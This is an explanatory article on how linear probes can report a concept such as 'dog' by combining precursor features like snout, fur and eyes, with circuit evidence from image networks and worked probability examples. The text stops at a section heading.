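# Linear probes and precursor features: the dog-detector example

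## What is a linear probe, and what is it supposed to show?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a neural network to test whether that activity carries information about a concept, such as whether a photograph shows a dog. Probes take little compute and are widely used, but their results are easy to overinterpret. A probe can identify dogs accurately from a part of the network that has detectors only for snouts, fur and eyes, because the probe itself combines the detectors' outputs.

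### Layers, activations and features

A neural network for images passes the colour values of the pixels through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled photographs until the last layer mostly gives the right answers, so nobody has to write a rule for recognising dogs.

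A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for one input. If a layer has 500 neurons, each photograph yields 500 numbers. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a single value for that photograph. The simplest direction is a single neuron, with a weight of one on that neuron's number and zero on all the others.

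Researchers care about neurons and directions because some of them correspond to recognisable things in the picture. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves in early layers and to floppy ears or wheels in later ones. Such a property is usually called a "feature", but the term is hard to define. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. It leans towards the third, while admitting that it is slightly circular. For the dog example, it is enough to define a feature as a property of the input that a network tracks with a neuron or a direction.

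A precursor feature is one that a later layer uses to compute another feature. In InceptionV1, for example, Olah and colleagues observed the network combining features for eyes, snout, fur and tongue to detect a dog head, so the snout feature is a precursor of the dog feature.

### Making a probe

The idea came from neuroscience, where researchers in the early 2000s began training classifiers on brain scans to work out what a person was looking at. Perhaps the first studies of this kind on language software date from 2015, according to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021). The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), in which Alain and Bengio attached such classifiers to the layers of image networks. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe takes a reading at one place without changing the network.

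Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the fourth layer of an image classifier carries information about dogs. The researcher first collects photographs and labels each one 1 if it shows a dog and 0 if it doesn't. This requires deciding what counts as a dog, including whether to count a wolf or a china spaniel. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probing can find only concepts that somebody has already thought of and defined well enough to label.

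The researcher then runs every photograph through the network, whose weights stay frozen, and records the fourth-layer activation, which we can write as h. The probe is a logistic regression fitted to these recordings:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each neuron in the layer, b is a constant, and w·h is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. The sigmoid function σ maps any total w·h + b to a number between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability of a dog. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives about 0.88, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12.

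Fitting means choosing w and b to minimize the average penalty across photographs. The penalty is −log p for a photograph with a dog and −log(1 − p) for one without, so confident mistakes are penalized most. Alain and Bengio note that this problem is convex, so the fitting procedure can't get stuck in a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. The fitted probe is a weighted sum and a threshold, since p exceeds one half exactly when w·h + b exceeds zero. Its weights are a direction in the sense given above.

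A probe's score is evidence about the categories only if the test photographs show different cats and dogs from those used to fit the probe. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) describes a decoder that distinguishes one image of a cat from one image of a dog. It would work on signals from the retina, because any two different images produce different patterns there. Adding more images doesn't help if the same ones are used for fitting and testing, since a probe with many weights can learn them individually.

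Overfitting is also a practical worry. The first layers of Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, produce a few million numbers per image, so Alain and Bengio fitted their probes there to a random subset of those numbers. A probe's score also means little on its own. Belinkov asks whether a score of 87.8 would be high or low. If nine photographs in ten have no dog, a classifier that always answers "no dog" scores 90 per cent.

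### Why the probe is linear

A more powerful probe than a weighted sum, such as a second neural network, would often score higher, but it could do the recognising itself. The pixels already contain all the information needed to tell whether a photograph shows a dog, so a strong enough probe attached to the raw pixels would simply be a dog classifier. Neuroscientists call this mistake "decoding from the retina", as Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) note in *Probing artificial neural networks*. Being able to decode objects from the retina does not mean that the retina recognises them.

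Alain and Bengio make the same point with a picture of a lion. A printout of the file's raw computer code contains at least as much information as the image on a screen, but only the image would let someone recognize the lion in time to escape. On this view, a network's layers contribute by putting information into a convenient format. A probe that can read any format can't measure that contribution.

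Another reason to use a weighted sum is that a neuron in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of the current one. If a feature lies along a direction, that neuron can detect it in a single step, as Elhage and colleagues explain. A linear probe therefore gives a rough idea of which features the rest of the network could easily use. Linear probes are also less able to memorise their training labels. Belinkov reports that when Hewitt and Liang gave probes randomly assigned labels, which can only be memorised, nonlinear probes tended to score worryingly well.

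The case for using linear probes is good but not conclusive. Ivanova and colleagues object that most steps from one layer to the next are nonlinear, so a linear probe is an imperfect stand-in for a later layer. Some features also don't lie along straight directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects examples that researchers have found laid out in circles, spirals and concentric shells. A low score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing. Some researchers want the best-performing probe, however complex, because they think it gives the best estimate of how much information is there. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) still finds no consensus on how complex a probe should be.

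For the dog example, the important limit is instead that a linear probe still does some computation itself. Requiring the probe to be linear rules out most kinds of computation, but it can still compute a weighted sum of its inputs.

### Three claims behind one score

People draw several conclusions from a good score, and often run them together. Belinkov found papers that took it as a sign of the quality of a layer's activations, or of the readability or extractability of the information in them, often without precise definitions of those words. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which deals with models that control robots, describes a similar spread in what researchers mean when they say that a network "represents" something. At the weak end they mean only that they can extract a correlated signal, and at the strong end that editing the signal steers the model. In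 the case of the dog, three claims need separating:

- "Dog" is decodable from a layer if a probe can predict it from the layer's activations.
- "Dog" is an explicit feature of the layer if the network has already computed a value for it, beyond the values for snout, fur and eyes.
- "Dog" is used if later layers read that value and the network's output depends on it.

A high score on fresh photographs establishes the first claim more or less by definition, but the second can still be false. Suppose a layer has neurons for snouts, fur and eyes, along with a few hundred others for grass, wheels and so on, but no learned feature for dogs as such. The probe can put positive weights on the snout, fur and eye neurons and set its threshold so that a photograph passes when enough of those parts are present. It scores well, but the probe is adding up the parts, which it learned to do from the researcher's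 labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a property that is "computable from" a layer and one that is "encoded in" it, and raises this as a worry about complex probes. The dog example shows that the worry also applies to linear probes whenever the concept is close to a sum of its parts.

The word "explicit" can mislead here because neuroscientists often use it more broadly. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a usage in which information is explicit if a downstream neuron could read it out directly. By that standard, the three-neuron layer would represent "dog" explicitly, and the second claim would mean the same as the first. The narrower sense distinguishes what a later neuron could compute from what the network has already computed.

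We can't safely tell from a probe's weights whether it relies on parts of a dog or on the whole. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a decoder with two measurements, one that mixes signal with noise and one that has only the same noise. The decoder gives the second a sizeable negative weight because subtracting it reduces the noise in the first. So a neuron can have a large weight without carrying any information about dogs. An informative neuron can also have a small weight, since the fitting procedure may rely on only one of two equally informative neurons.

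A linear probe can score well even when the network has learned no feature for it to detect. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) scrambled pairs of numbers using a fixed set of random wave functions and fed the result into a small, untrained network. A linear probe (here predicting quantities instead of yes-or-no labels) recovered the original pair almost perfectly once the network was about 100 neurons wide. They conclude that the common practice of calling something "represented" whenever a linear probe does well is too permissive. Two smooth quantities are a far easier target than dogs in photographs, so this does not mean that any random network would yield a good dog probe.

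The third claim can fail even when the second holds. Suppose an engineer takes a network with a proper dog neuron, keeps its early layers, and retrains the later ones to classify whether a photograph was taken indoors. The dog neuron still fires at dogs. If the new layers give it a weight of zero, nothing in the output depends on it, but a probe on it would score just as well as before the retraining. Barez and colleagues mention "leftover" information of this kind, which earlier processing produced and later layers do not use. Experiments support the general point. Belinkov describes work in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on examples that all shared the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. They found that a probe might learn to predict it anyway.

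Which of these claims need to be true depends on what the probe is for. Flagging photographs of dogs requires only the first claim. Identifying the layer at which the network recognises a dog requires the second, and explaining the network's answer requires all three.

### Snouts and fishermen's fingers

In their review of the field's unsolved problems, Sharkey and colleagues give the standard warning about probes: "Probes detect correlations, rather than causal variables, in hidden activations". A probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the network's output. They conclude that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses, then test those hypotheses by other means, such as intervening on the network. They add that activations contain so many numbers that some will correlate with the label by chance, so a probe also needs testing on data that differ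 from the training set in relevant ways.

Such warnings usually concern a spurious cue. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A "fish" probe could rely on the same cue and would do well as long as the photographs came from anglers. *Decoding Task Progress* gives a robot example, in which a probe should report the position of whatever object the robot has been told to pick up. If that object was always a red mug in training, the probe may have learned to track red mugs. In both cases the correlation is an accident of data collection. Better data expose it, because a probe that relies on it fails when the fish is in a river or the robot is told to pick up a blue plate.

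Snouts are different because dogs have them in every dataset. Foxes and bears also have snouts, fur and eyes, so these parts do not define a dog, but they are a legitimate part of recognising one, and the network builds its dog detector from them. Testing the dog probe on new breeds, cameras and backgrounds therefore won't lower its score much. Finding out whether the probe detects the parts or the whole dog requires pictures that ordinary datasets rarely include. Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest artificial images with only some of the distinctive features, because even a perfect separation of cats from dogs does not show whether it depends on the shape of the ears or of the eyes.

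The causal half of the warning does not quite cover the problem either, because the snout, fur and eye neurons do affect the network's eventual answer. A dog probe that reads them has found activity that correlates with dogs for good reasons and helps cause the output "dog", but the layer may still contain no dog feature. Olah and colleagues noted in 2020 that people arguing about what networks detect had no clear language for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and an object detector.

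## How does an image network build a dog detector from snouts, fur and eyes?

The layer with separate neurons for snouts, fur and eyes simplifies a real circuit in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues traced how that network assembles dog heads from such parts over several layers. They trained no probes on it, so the warning about dog probes is an illustration based on their circuit, not one of their findings. The forum post *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* raises the general worry about nonlinear probes, and Barez and colleagues raise a similar one about complex probes.

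InceptionV1 learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection that includes about a hundred breeds of dog. Dog features help the network tell these breeds apart, and many of its neurons respond to them.

The position of the parts matters too. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron's weights at every position in the picture. A snout neuron produces a map of numbers that are high wherever there is a snout. A neuron in the next layer takes input from a small window of that map, often five positions by five, and has a separate weight for each position. If the weight is positive on the left of the window and negative on the right, a snout raises the later neuron's total only when it is on the left.

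### The dog-head circuit

A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. The dog-head circuit spans four layers. In three of them, it has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step the pathways inhibit each other through negative weights, so evidence for a left-facing head counts against a right-facing one. Some neurons respond to a head with a neck only when the head is on the correct side of the neck.

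Later neurons take positive input from both pathways and respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces, a pattern Olah and colleagues call "unioning over cases". Left-facing and right-facing heads excite these neurons from regions that extend in different directions, so the snouts meet at the same point.

A toy version shows what the inhibition does. Let L be the evidence for a left-facing head at some spot and R the evidence for a right-facing one. The left neuron outputs max(0, L − R), the right neuron outputs max(0, R − L), and the last neuron adds the two. The result is 1 if one of L and R is 1 and the other is 0, but 0 if both are 1. This is XOR ("one or the other but not both"), which the real circuit partly resembles. No weighted sum of L and R with a single threshold can reproduce XOR. A linear probe could still do well with L + R, because photographs rarely contain strong evidence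 for both directions in the same place.

Olah and colleagues point out that the network could have used a much cruder method, responding to eyes, fur and snout as "a jumble of them together", regardless of where each part was. They were somewhat surprised that training produced anything better. They add in a note that the parts also influence the later head detectors by more direct pathways, which bypass the left and right cases. They give no figures for how much each route contributes, so the finished detector may still respond in part to eyes, fur and snout regardless of their arrangement.

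A linear probe for dogs can respond to a jumble of dog parts even if the network's own dog neuron does not. This can happen when a researcher averages each neuron's activation map over the whole picture before fitting the probe. The averages measure how much snout, fur and eye there is but not how the parts are arranged, and the probe can only add up the amounts.

### Head, snout or fur?

*An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides of a 2020 talk by Olah, examines whether neuron 409 in layer 4b (4b:409) responds to dog heads or just to something that dog heads have. The first evidence is a set of dataset examples, which are photographs that make the neuron fire. They suggest a dog-head detector, but Olah lists two other explanations. The neuron could be a snout detector that takes in a large area of the picture, or it could respond to a fur texture that occurs only on heads. As with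 the dog probe, more photographs of dogs would not show which explanation is right.

Feature visualization helps to separate these explanations. A program starts with an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation until it is very high. If the neuron detected only fur or only snouts, the resulting image should show just that feature. For 4b:409, the image combined snout, eyes and fur in an overall structure, which Olah describes as "something more like a dog head".

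Everything in a visualization is there because it made the neuron fire more, so its link to the neuron's firing is causal. Dataset examples show what excites the neuron in practice, and they may reveal a second, unrelated kind of image that also does so. Neither method fully rules out a neuron that just adds up parts, because the image that most excites such a neuron would also contain all of them. The arrangement of the parts is better evidence than their presence, but it can be hard to read. Olah and colleagues describe the geometry in their visualization of a dog-head neuron as impossible, though very informative.

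Visualizations can also mislead. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, showed people images generated for neurons in AlexNet, an earlier image classifier. Everyone who saw the images for one neuron agreed that they showed an object, and the label was "dogs". The photograph that activated this neuron most strongly showed a flat-coated retriever. But the category that scored highest on a measure based on average activation was "monitor" (a computer screen).

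### Seven kinds of evidence

Olah and colleagues argued most thoroughly for curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved lines at a particular angle. They gave seven arguments and noted that none was specific to curves. The table shows how far each applies to dog-head detectors.

| Evidence | Curve detectors | Dog heads |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimized images reliably contain curves | Carries over |
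| Dataset examples | The strongest photographs have curves at the expected angle, and weaker ones have less perfect curves | Carries over |
| Synthetic examples | Neurons respond to artificial curves but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners | Possible with a 3D model of a dog's head, but more work |
| Joint tuning | As a curve rotates, one neuron stops firing and the next one starts | No equivalent result for dogs |
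| Feature implementation | The incoming weights amount to a procedure for detecting curves | Carries over, through the left and right pathways |
| Feature use | Later neurons use the curves to detect circles, spirals and similar shapes | Should carry over, by tracing the outgoing weights |
| Handwritten circuit | Weights set by hand produce similar detectors | Done for curves only |

The last three arguments concern circuits, and Olah and colleagues consider them easy to apply to complex features, while some of the others take a lot of effort. Feature implementation is probably the most useful for the dog question because it shows how the network computes a neuron's value, not only what that value correlates with. For example, strong incoming weights from eye neurons would be hard to explain if the neuron detected only snouts. The handwritten test is more demanding. Olah describes a short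 program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers to produce working curve detectors. No handwritten circuit on that scale exists for dog heads.

The team also removed the network's detector for a right-facing head and neck, and the network then misclassified animals that faced right. This is evidence that the network uses the feature. It also suggests that the detector responds to more than fur or a snout, because removing a detector for either alone should have harmed the classification of left-facing animals just as much. However, Olah gives no error rates, and the result is about animals in general, so it does not show that the neuron is specific to dogs.

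### Counting parts and wholes

A circuit traced by hand is a single case, and comparing whole layers requires an automatic method. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a collection of pictures in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they marked the regions where its activation was in the top half per cent. They then compared those regions with the labelled regions for each concept:

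IoU = (area in both regions) / (area in either region)

A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if its intersection over union (IoU) score exceeded 0.04. This is a generous standard, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8 per cent of their area. In AlexNet, detectors for colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth.

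Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied a version of the method to VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers that they had trained to classify scenes such as kitchens and airfields. They counted how many different concepts had at least one matching neuron:

| Layer | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
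| Two before the last convolutional layer | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Last convolutional layer | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |

The number of part detectors peaks in an earlier layer than the number of object detectors, as we would expect if the network builds objects from parts. But the number of part detectors barely falls while the number of object detectors nearly doubles, so the last layer contains both. A probe that detects dogs in such a layer could be using features for the whole dog, its parts or both. The counts also do not show that the network built any particular object detector from particular part detectors, because the method does not trace connections.

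Objects can also be precursor features. The four neurons that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. When those four out of 512 neurons were removed, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

In the 2017 work, Bau and colleagues also used a random rotation Q to replace the 256 neurons of AlexNet's fifth layer with mixtures of them. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, but no information was lost, because a later layer could undo the rotation. A linear probe can adjust in the same way, since rotating both its weights w and the activations h leaves its output unchanged, (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h. The probe can therefore be equally accurate whether "dog" has its own neuron or is spread over many. The dog direction still exists after the rotation, so counting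 the neurons that detect concepts can miss explicit features that lie along directions that don't match a single neuron.

A neuron's label can change when the network is retrained. The project page for *Network Dissection* shows a "dog" detector that became a "waterfall" detector after a network trained to recognize objects was retrained to recognize scenes.

Gale and colleagues doubt that neurons like these should be called object detectors. Of the 60 photographs that most activated one AlexNet neuron, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, but 72 of the 1,241 Monarch photographs did not activate it at all. At the activation threshold that best separated Monarchs from other images, more than 99 per cent of the photographs above that threshold showed something other than a Monarch.

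That last figure sounds worse than it is, because Monarchs are rare. Among about 720,000 photographs, a detector that wrongly accepted only one in a hundred of the others would still produce nearly six false alarms for every Monarch. Scoring neurons against single ImageNet categories would also make a general dog-head neuron look unselective, because it should respond to a hundred breeds. The Monarchs that the neuron missed are harder to dismiss. Gale and colleagues suggest that it responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than elsewhere. They accept that how selective an "object detector" must be is partly a matter of terminology. Olah and colleagues had noticed a similar gap in vocabulary.

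### Parts and wholes in newer models

Single neurons are an awkward unit of analysis because many respond to unrelated things. InceptionV1 has a car neuron that combines windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues found that in the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They think this saves neurons, and it does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

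Researchers have since turned to sparse dictionaries, which are learned sets of directions, only a few of which are active at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to InceptionV1's early layers, found curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons, and separated some mixed neurons into cleaner features. As with probes, though, the features a dictionary finds may not be the ones the model uses in its computations. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that dictionaries are likely to find features that describe the statistics of the activations.

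One response is to test the connections between features, as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) does for vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and pass information between them. People labelled about 6,600 dictionary features across every layer of three such models. Colours and lines were common in early layers and objects in later ones, and a feature for animal foreheads appeared in between. Removing features from the traced circuits weakened later features in the same circuits more than the same test did in randomly chosen sets of features.

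The clearest example is a Granny Smith apple. Features for green dominate layers 0 to 5, features for round shapes appear at layer 6, and features for round fruits appear by layer 8. A feature that fires only for Granny Smiths appears at layer 9 and persists to the last layer. A probe at layer 8 could presumably detect the apple by adding the green and round-fruit features, one layer before the network has a single feature for it.

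Some of the features a network uses to detect an object aren't parts of that object. The same study traced a "freight car" feature to features for containers, wheels and graffiti, because freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them. The researchers tested how well the model could tell pictures of the real object from pictures with only the misleading cue. Removing misleading features such as graffiti raised the score from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, and hardly changed overall accuracy.

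The same order extends to abstract concepts. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how models recognise icons for ideas such as "angry". Colours and simple shapes came first, then object-like features such as fire or a face, and finally the abstract concept. The models processed icons containing written words differently. Interventions supported the role of the intermediate features, but the researchers named those features using correlations with a language model's descriptions of the icons. The evidence that a feature contributes to "angry" is therefore stronger than the evidence that "fire" is the right name for it.

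In all these models, the order emerged from training. *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (2026) tests designs that build it in, including one that first divides a picture into parts and then groups the parts into objects.

Newer models also contain features that fit neither category. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) extracted 32,000 features from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. They found two dominant features for each ImageNet category. For rabbits, one fires on the rabbit and the other fires everywhere else in the picture, but only when the picture contains a rabbit. A method such as Network Dissection, which names features by where they fire, would probably label the second one "grass".

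## Why can a probe report "dog" when only the parts are there?

If a layer has neurons for snouts, fur and eyes, detecting dogs takes only a little more computation, which a linear probe can do itself. Two worked examples show what the probe does when each part is an unreliable clue (the noisy-parts example) and when "dog" means that all three parts are present (the exact-conjunction example).

### Adding up noisy parts

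Suppose that a layer has three relevant neurons, which detect snouts, fur and eyes, and that the network hasn't computed a value for "dog". Each neuron outputs 1 if its part is visible and 0 if it isn't. Half the photographs in a collection show dogs. Snout, fur and eyes are each visible in 90 per cent of the dog photographs. In the others, snouts are visible in 10 per cent, and fur and eyes are each visible in 20 per cent. The parts occur independently within each group, so among the dog photographs, fur is equally likely to be visible whether or not the snout is.

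The best way to combine the clues is with odds, the probability of a dog divided by the probability of no dog. The odds start at 1 because half the photographs show dogs. A visible snout multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, since snouts are nine times as common in the dog photographs as in the others, and a missing snout multiplies them by 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. For fur and for eyes, the factor is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 if the part is visible and 0.1/0.8 = 1/8 if it is missing.

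Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, which a linear probe can do. If all three parts are missing, the odds are 1/9 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/576, so the probe's constant is −log 576, or about −6.36. Changing the snout from missing to visible replaces a factor of 1/9 with a factor of 9, which multiplies the odds by 81, so the snout's weight is log 81, or about 4.39. Fur and eyes each multiply the odds by 36, for a weight of about 3.58. The result is

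log-odds of a dog = 4.39 × snout + 3.58 × fur + 3.58 × eyes − 6.36

This has the same form as the total w·h + b in a logistic regression, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability. The average penalty is lowest when the probe outputs the true probabilities, so with enough photographs, fitting will produce these weights. The table gives the result for every combination of parts, using unrounded weights.

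| Parts visible | Per 1,000 dog photographs | Per 1,000 others | Probe's total | Probability of a dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 576 | −6.36 | 0.002 |
| Fur only | 9 | 144 | −2.77 | 0.06 |
| Eyes only | 9 | 144 | −2.77 | 0.06 |
| Snout only | 9 | 64 | −1.96 | 0.12 |
| Fur and eyes | 81 | 36 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Snout and fur | 81 | 16 | 1.62 | 0.84 |
| Snout and eyes | 81 | 16 | 1.62 | 0.84 |
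| All three | 729 | 4 | 5.21 | 0.99 |

The total is above zero exactly when at least two parts are visible. This rule accepts 972 of every 1,000 dogs and wrongly accepts 72 of every 1,000 other pictures, so the probe is right 95 per cent of the time. The snout neuron alone is right 90 per cent of the time, and fur or eyes alone 85 per cent. The probe's lead over every single neuron comes entirely from pooling three clues, so it is not a sign that the probe has found something new in the layer.

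A more powerful probe reading the same three neurons would do no better, because the linear probe already picks the more common group for each combination of parts. Suppose the next layer keeps the three part neurons and adds a dog neuron that fires when at least two of them do. A probe on that layer would still score 95 per cent, because the new neuron depends only on the other three and so adds no information. Probes can therefore score the same on a layer with an explicit dog feature as on a layer without one.

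### How general is the result?

In *Linear Separation and Learning*, Minsky and Papert (1968) studied perceptrons, early learning machines that compared a weighted sum of simple yes-or-no tests with a threshold. They showed that if the tests are independent within each class, a weighted sum and a threshold are always the most accurate way to combine them, even if the classes overlap and no rule could separate them perfectly. They found it "astounding that this is achieved by a linear formula" and compared the calculation to a balance scale, on which each test adds its "weight of evidence" to one side or the other.

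Minsky and Papert also stressed that the independence condition is hard to meet. They expected it to hold when test results vary because of noise in separate mechanisms, but not when they vary because a class contains different kinds of example. Dogs are the second case, since a photo of a dog from behind shows neither its snout nor its eyes.

Adding up parts helps to the extent that their neurons make different mistakes. Suppose, in the extreme case, that the eye neuron fires exactly when the snout neuron does. The two together then give no more information than the snout alone. Fur is too weak a clue to overturn the snout in either direction, so the probe's accuracy drops back to 90 per cent. The formula above would count the snout evidence twice. Logistic regression avoids this by fitting all the weights together, so it could split the snout's weight between the two neurons.

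The researcher's choice of photographs also affects the rule. If only one photograph in ten shows a dog, the odds start at 1/9 instead of 1, which lowers the probe's constant from −6.36 to −8.55 but doesn't change the weights. A snout and fur now total −0.58, so the probe accepts a picture only if all three parts are visible, and it is right about 97 per cent of the time. The rule has changed from "any two parts" to "all three parts" while the network has stayed the same, so the probe can't have found the rule in the layer.

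### When "dog" means all three parts

In the exact-conjunction example, each of three parts is visible in half the pictures, independently of the others. A picture counts as a dog exactly when all three parts are visible, so one picture in eight is a dog. A probe that adds the three neurons' activations and reports "dog" when the sum exceeds 2.5 classifies every picture correctly.

It is much harder to recover the dog value itself, a number that is 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else, using a weighted sum with no threshold. The sum that comes closest, measured by average squared error, is

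estimate = (snout + fur + eyes − 1) / 4

Each part's weight is its covariance with the dog value (1/16) divided by its own variance (1/4), which gives 1/4. The constant makes the average estimate equal the average dog value, 1/8.

| Number of parts visible | Share of pictures | Dog value | Best linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.5 |

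The estimate is often wrong because it rises by the same amount with each part, while the dog value stays at 0 until the third part appears and then jumps to 1. The variance of the dog value is 1/8 × 7/8 = 7/64, and the estimate's average squared error is 4/64, so the estimate explains 3/7 of the variance, or about 43 per cent.

The probe itself supplies the nonlinear jump. Suppose a logistic regression gives each part a weight of 10 and sets its constant to −25. With two parts visible, the total is −5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.007; with three, the total is 5, which becomes 0.993. The probe's output looks just like that of a dog neuron, although no such neuron exists. Larger weights make the jump steeper and always lower the training loss, so the fitting procedure will keep raising them unless the researcher stops it or adds a penalty for large weights.

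A neuron in the next layer could take the same step. If it computes max(0, snout + fur + eyes − 2), its output is 1 for a dog and 0 for anything else, and a weighted sum that includes this output explains all of the variance instead of 3/7. The probe is 100 per cent accurate in both layers, so its accuracy doesn't show that anything has changed between them.

The gap widens quickly as the number of parts grows. With n independent parts, each visible in half the pictures, the best linear estimate explains n/(2ⁿ − 1) of the variance, which is 16 per cent for five parts and about 1 per cent for ten. A probe that counts the parts, with its threshold at n − ½, still classifies every picture correctly.

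These figures depend on near misses, which are pictures with some of the parts but not all of them. If every picture had either all three parts or none, the sum divided by three would equal the dog value exactly, and no nonlinear step would be needed. Ordinary photographs probably lie in between, because most pictures of cars and kitchens contain few dog parts. Explained variance could help reveal a missing dog feature, but only if the pictures include enough near misses.

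### AND, OR and XOR

Both examples follow from a general rule about features that are either on or off. If a linear probe can read features A and B from a layer, it can also read "A and B" and "A or B" without further computation by the network. With values of 0 and 1, A + B exceeds 1.5 only when both are on, and it exceeds 0.5 when at least one is. If the features lie along directions instead of single neurons, the probe adds the two directions. It can also rule out a feature by giving it a negative weight. For example, snout − feathers exceeds 0.5 only for a picture with a snout and no feathers.

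A linear probe can't detect XOR, the "one but not both" function from the dog-head circuit. If a probe with weights u and v and constant c could detect it, its total would have to be positive for A alone (u + c) and for B alone (v + c), but not for neither (c) or for both (u + v + c). The totals for the two cases it should accept add up to u + v + 2c, and so do the totals for the two it should reject. This is a contradiction, because the first sum must be positive and the second must not be.

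Minsky and Papert give an extreme example of this failure. A coin toss decides the result of one test. A second test gives the same result if the object belongs to one class and the opposite result if it belongs to the other. Each result looks random on its own, but comparing the two identifies the class with certainty. The tests aren't independent within each class, so the argument for a weighted sum no longer applies.

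A probe can still score 75 per cent on XOR if all four combinations of A and B are equally common, because a probe for "A or B" agrees with XOR in three of the four. If a probe does much better than that, as some have on language models, the layer must carry something beyond separate on-off values for A and B.

A linear probe can compute 14 of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two features, all but XOR and its opposite. With three features it can compute 104 of 256, and with four only 1,882 of 65,536, so it can't compute most ways of combining several parts. But it can always compute "all of these", "any of these" and "at least three of these five", and many everyday categories are roughly of this kind. This helps explain why probes for such categories so often succeed.

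The rule can't be applied repeatedly, which is why having an explicit feature makes a practical difference. Suppose a picture counts as a dog if it shows a face, meaning a snout and eyes, or a rear, meaning a tail and haunches. One linear probe can read "face" from the part neurons and another can read "rear", but no single linear probe on those neurons can read "face or rear". It would have to accept snout with eyes and tail with haunches, but reject snout with tail and eyes with haunches. The two accepted pairs contain the same four parts as the two rejected pairs, so their weights add up to the same total, which leads to the same contradiction as for XOR.

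If the network has already computed a face neuron and a rear neuron, the problem disappears, because the probe only has to add them. Computing a feature also helps later layers, even if a probe could already read it, because their neurons can then combine it with other features in one step. A linear probe on the parts could still score well on ordinary photographs, because few of them show eyes and haunches without a snout or a tail, and those are the ones it gets wrong.

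### Features that come in degrees

Even if a linear probe can read two features, the rule can fail when their underlying values are continuous. Suppose the snout and fur neurons each independently output a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A part counts as present if its number is above 0.5, so a probe can read each part perfectly.

"Snout and fur" now corresponds to one quarter of a square, and no straight line can separate that quarter from the rest. Suppose one picture has a snout value of 1 and a fur value of 0.49, and another has these values reversed. Neither has both parts, so a correct probe must reject both. It must then also reject the picture halfway between them, because its total is the average of theirs. But both values in that picture are 0.745, so both parts are present.

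Even here, the best line is right for 11 pictures in 12, or about 92 per cent. It adds the two numbers and puts the threshold at 4/3. Always answering "no" would be right for 75 per cent. The example is also hard for a linear probe because there is no gap between "present" and "absent", so a value of 0.51 counts as a snout and 0.49 does not. If the values cluster tightly around one level for "on" and another for "off", the rule holds almost perfectly.

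Graded values also let one part make up for another. A probe that requires a total above 2.5 will accept a picture with no fur and no eyes if the snout neuron outputs 3. Worked examples can't show whether this matters in practice, because that depends on how strongly the neurons respond and what the photographs contain.

### A classifier that only adds up patches

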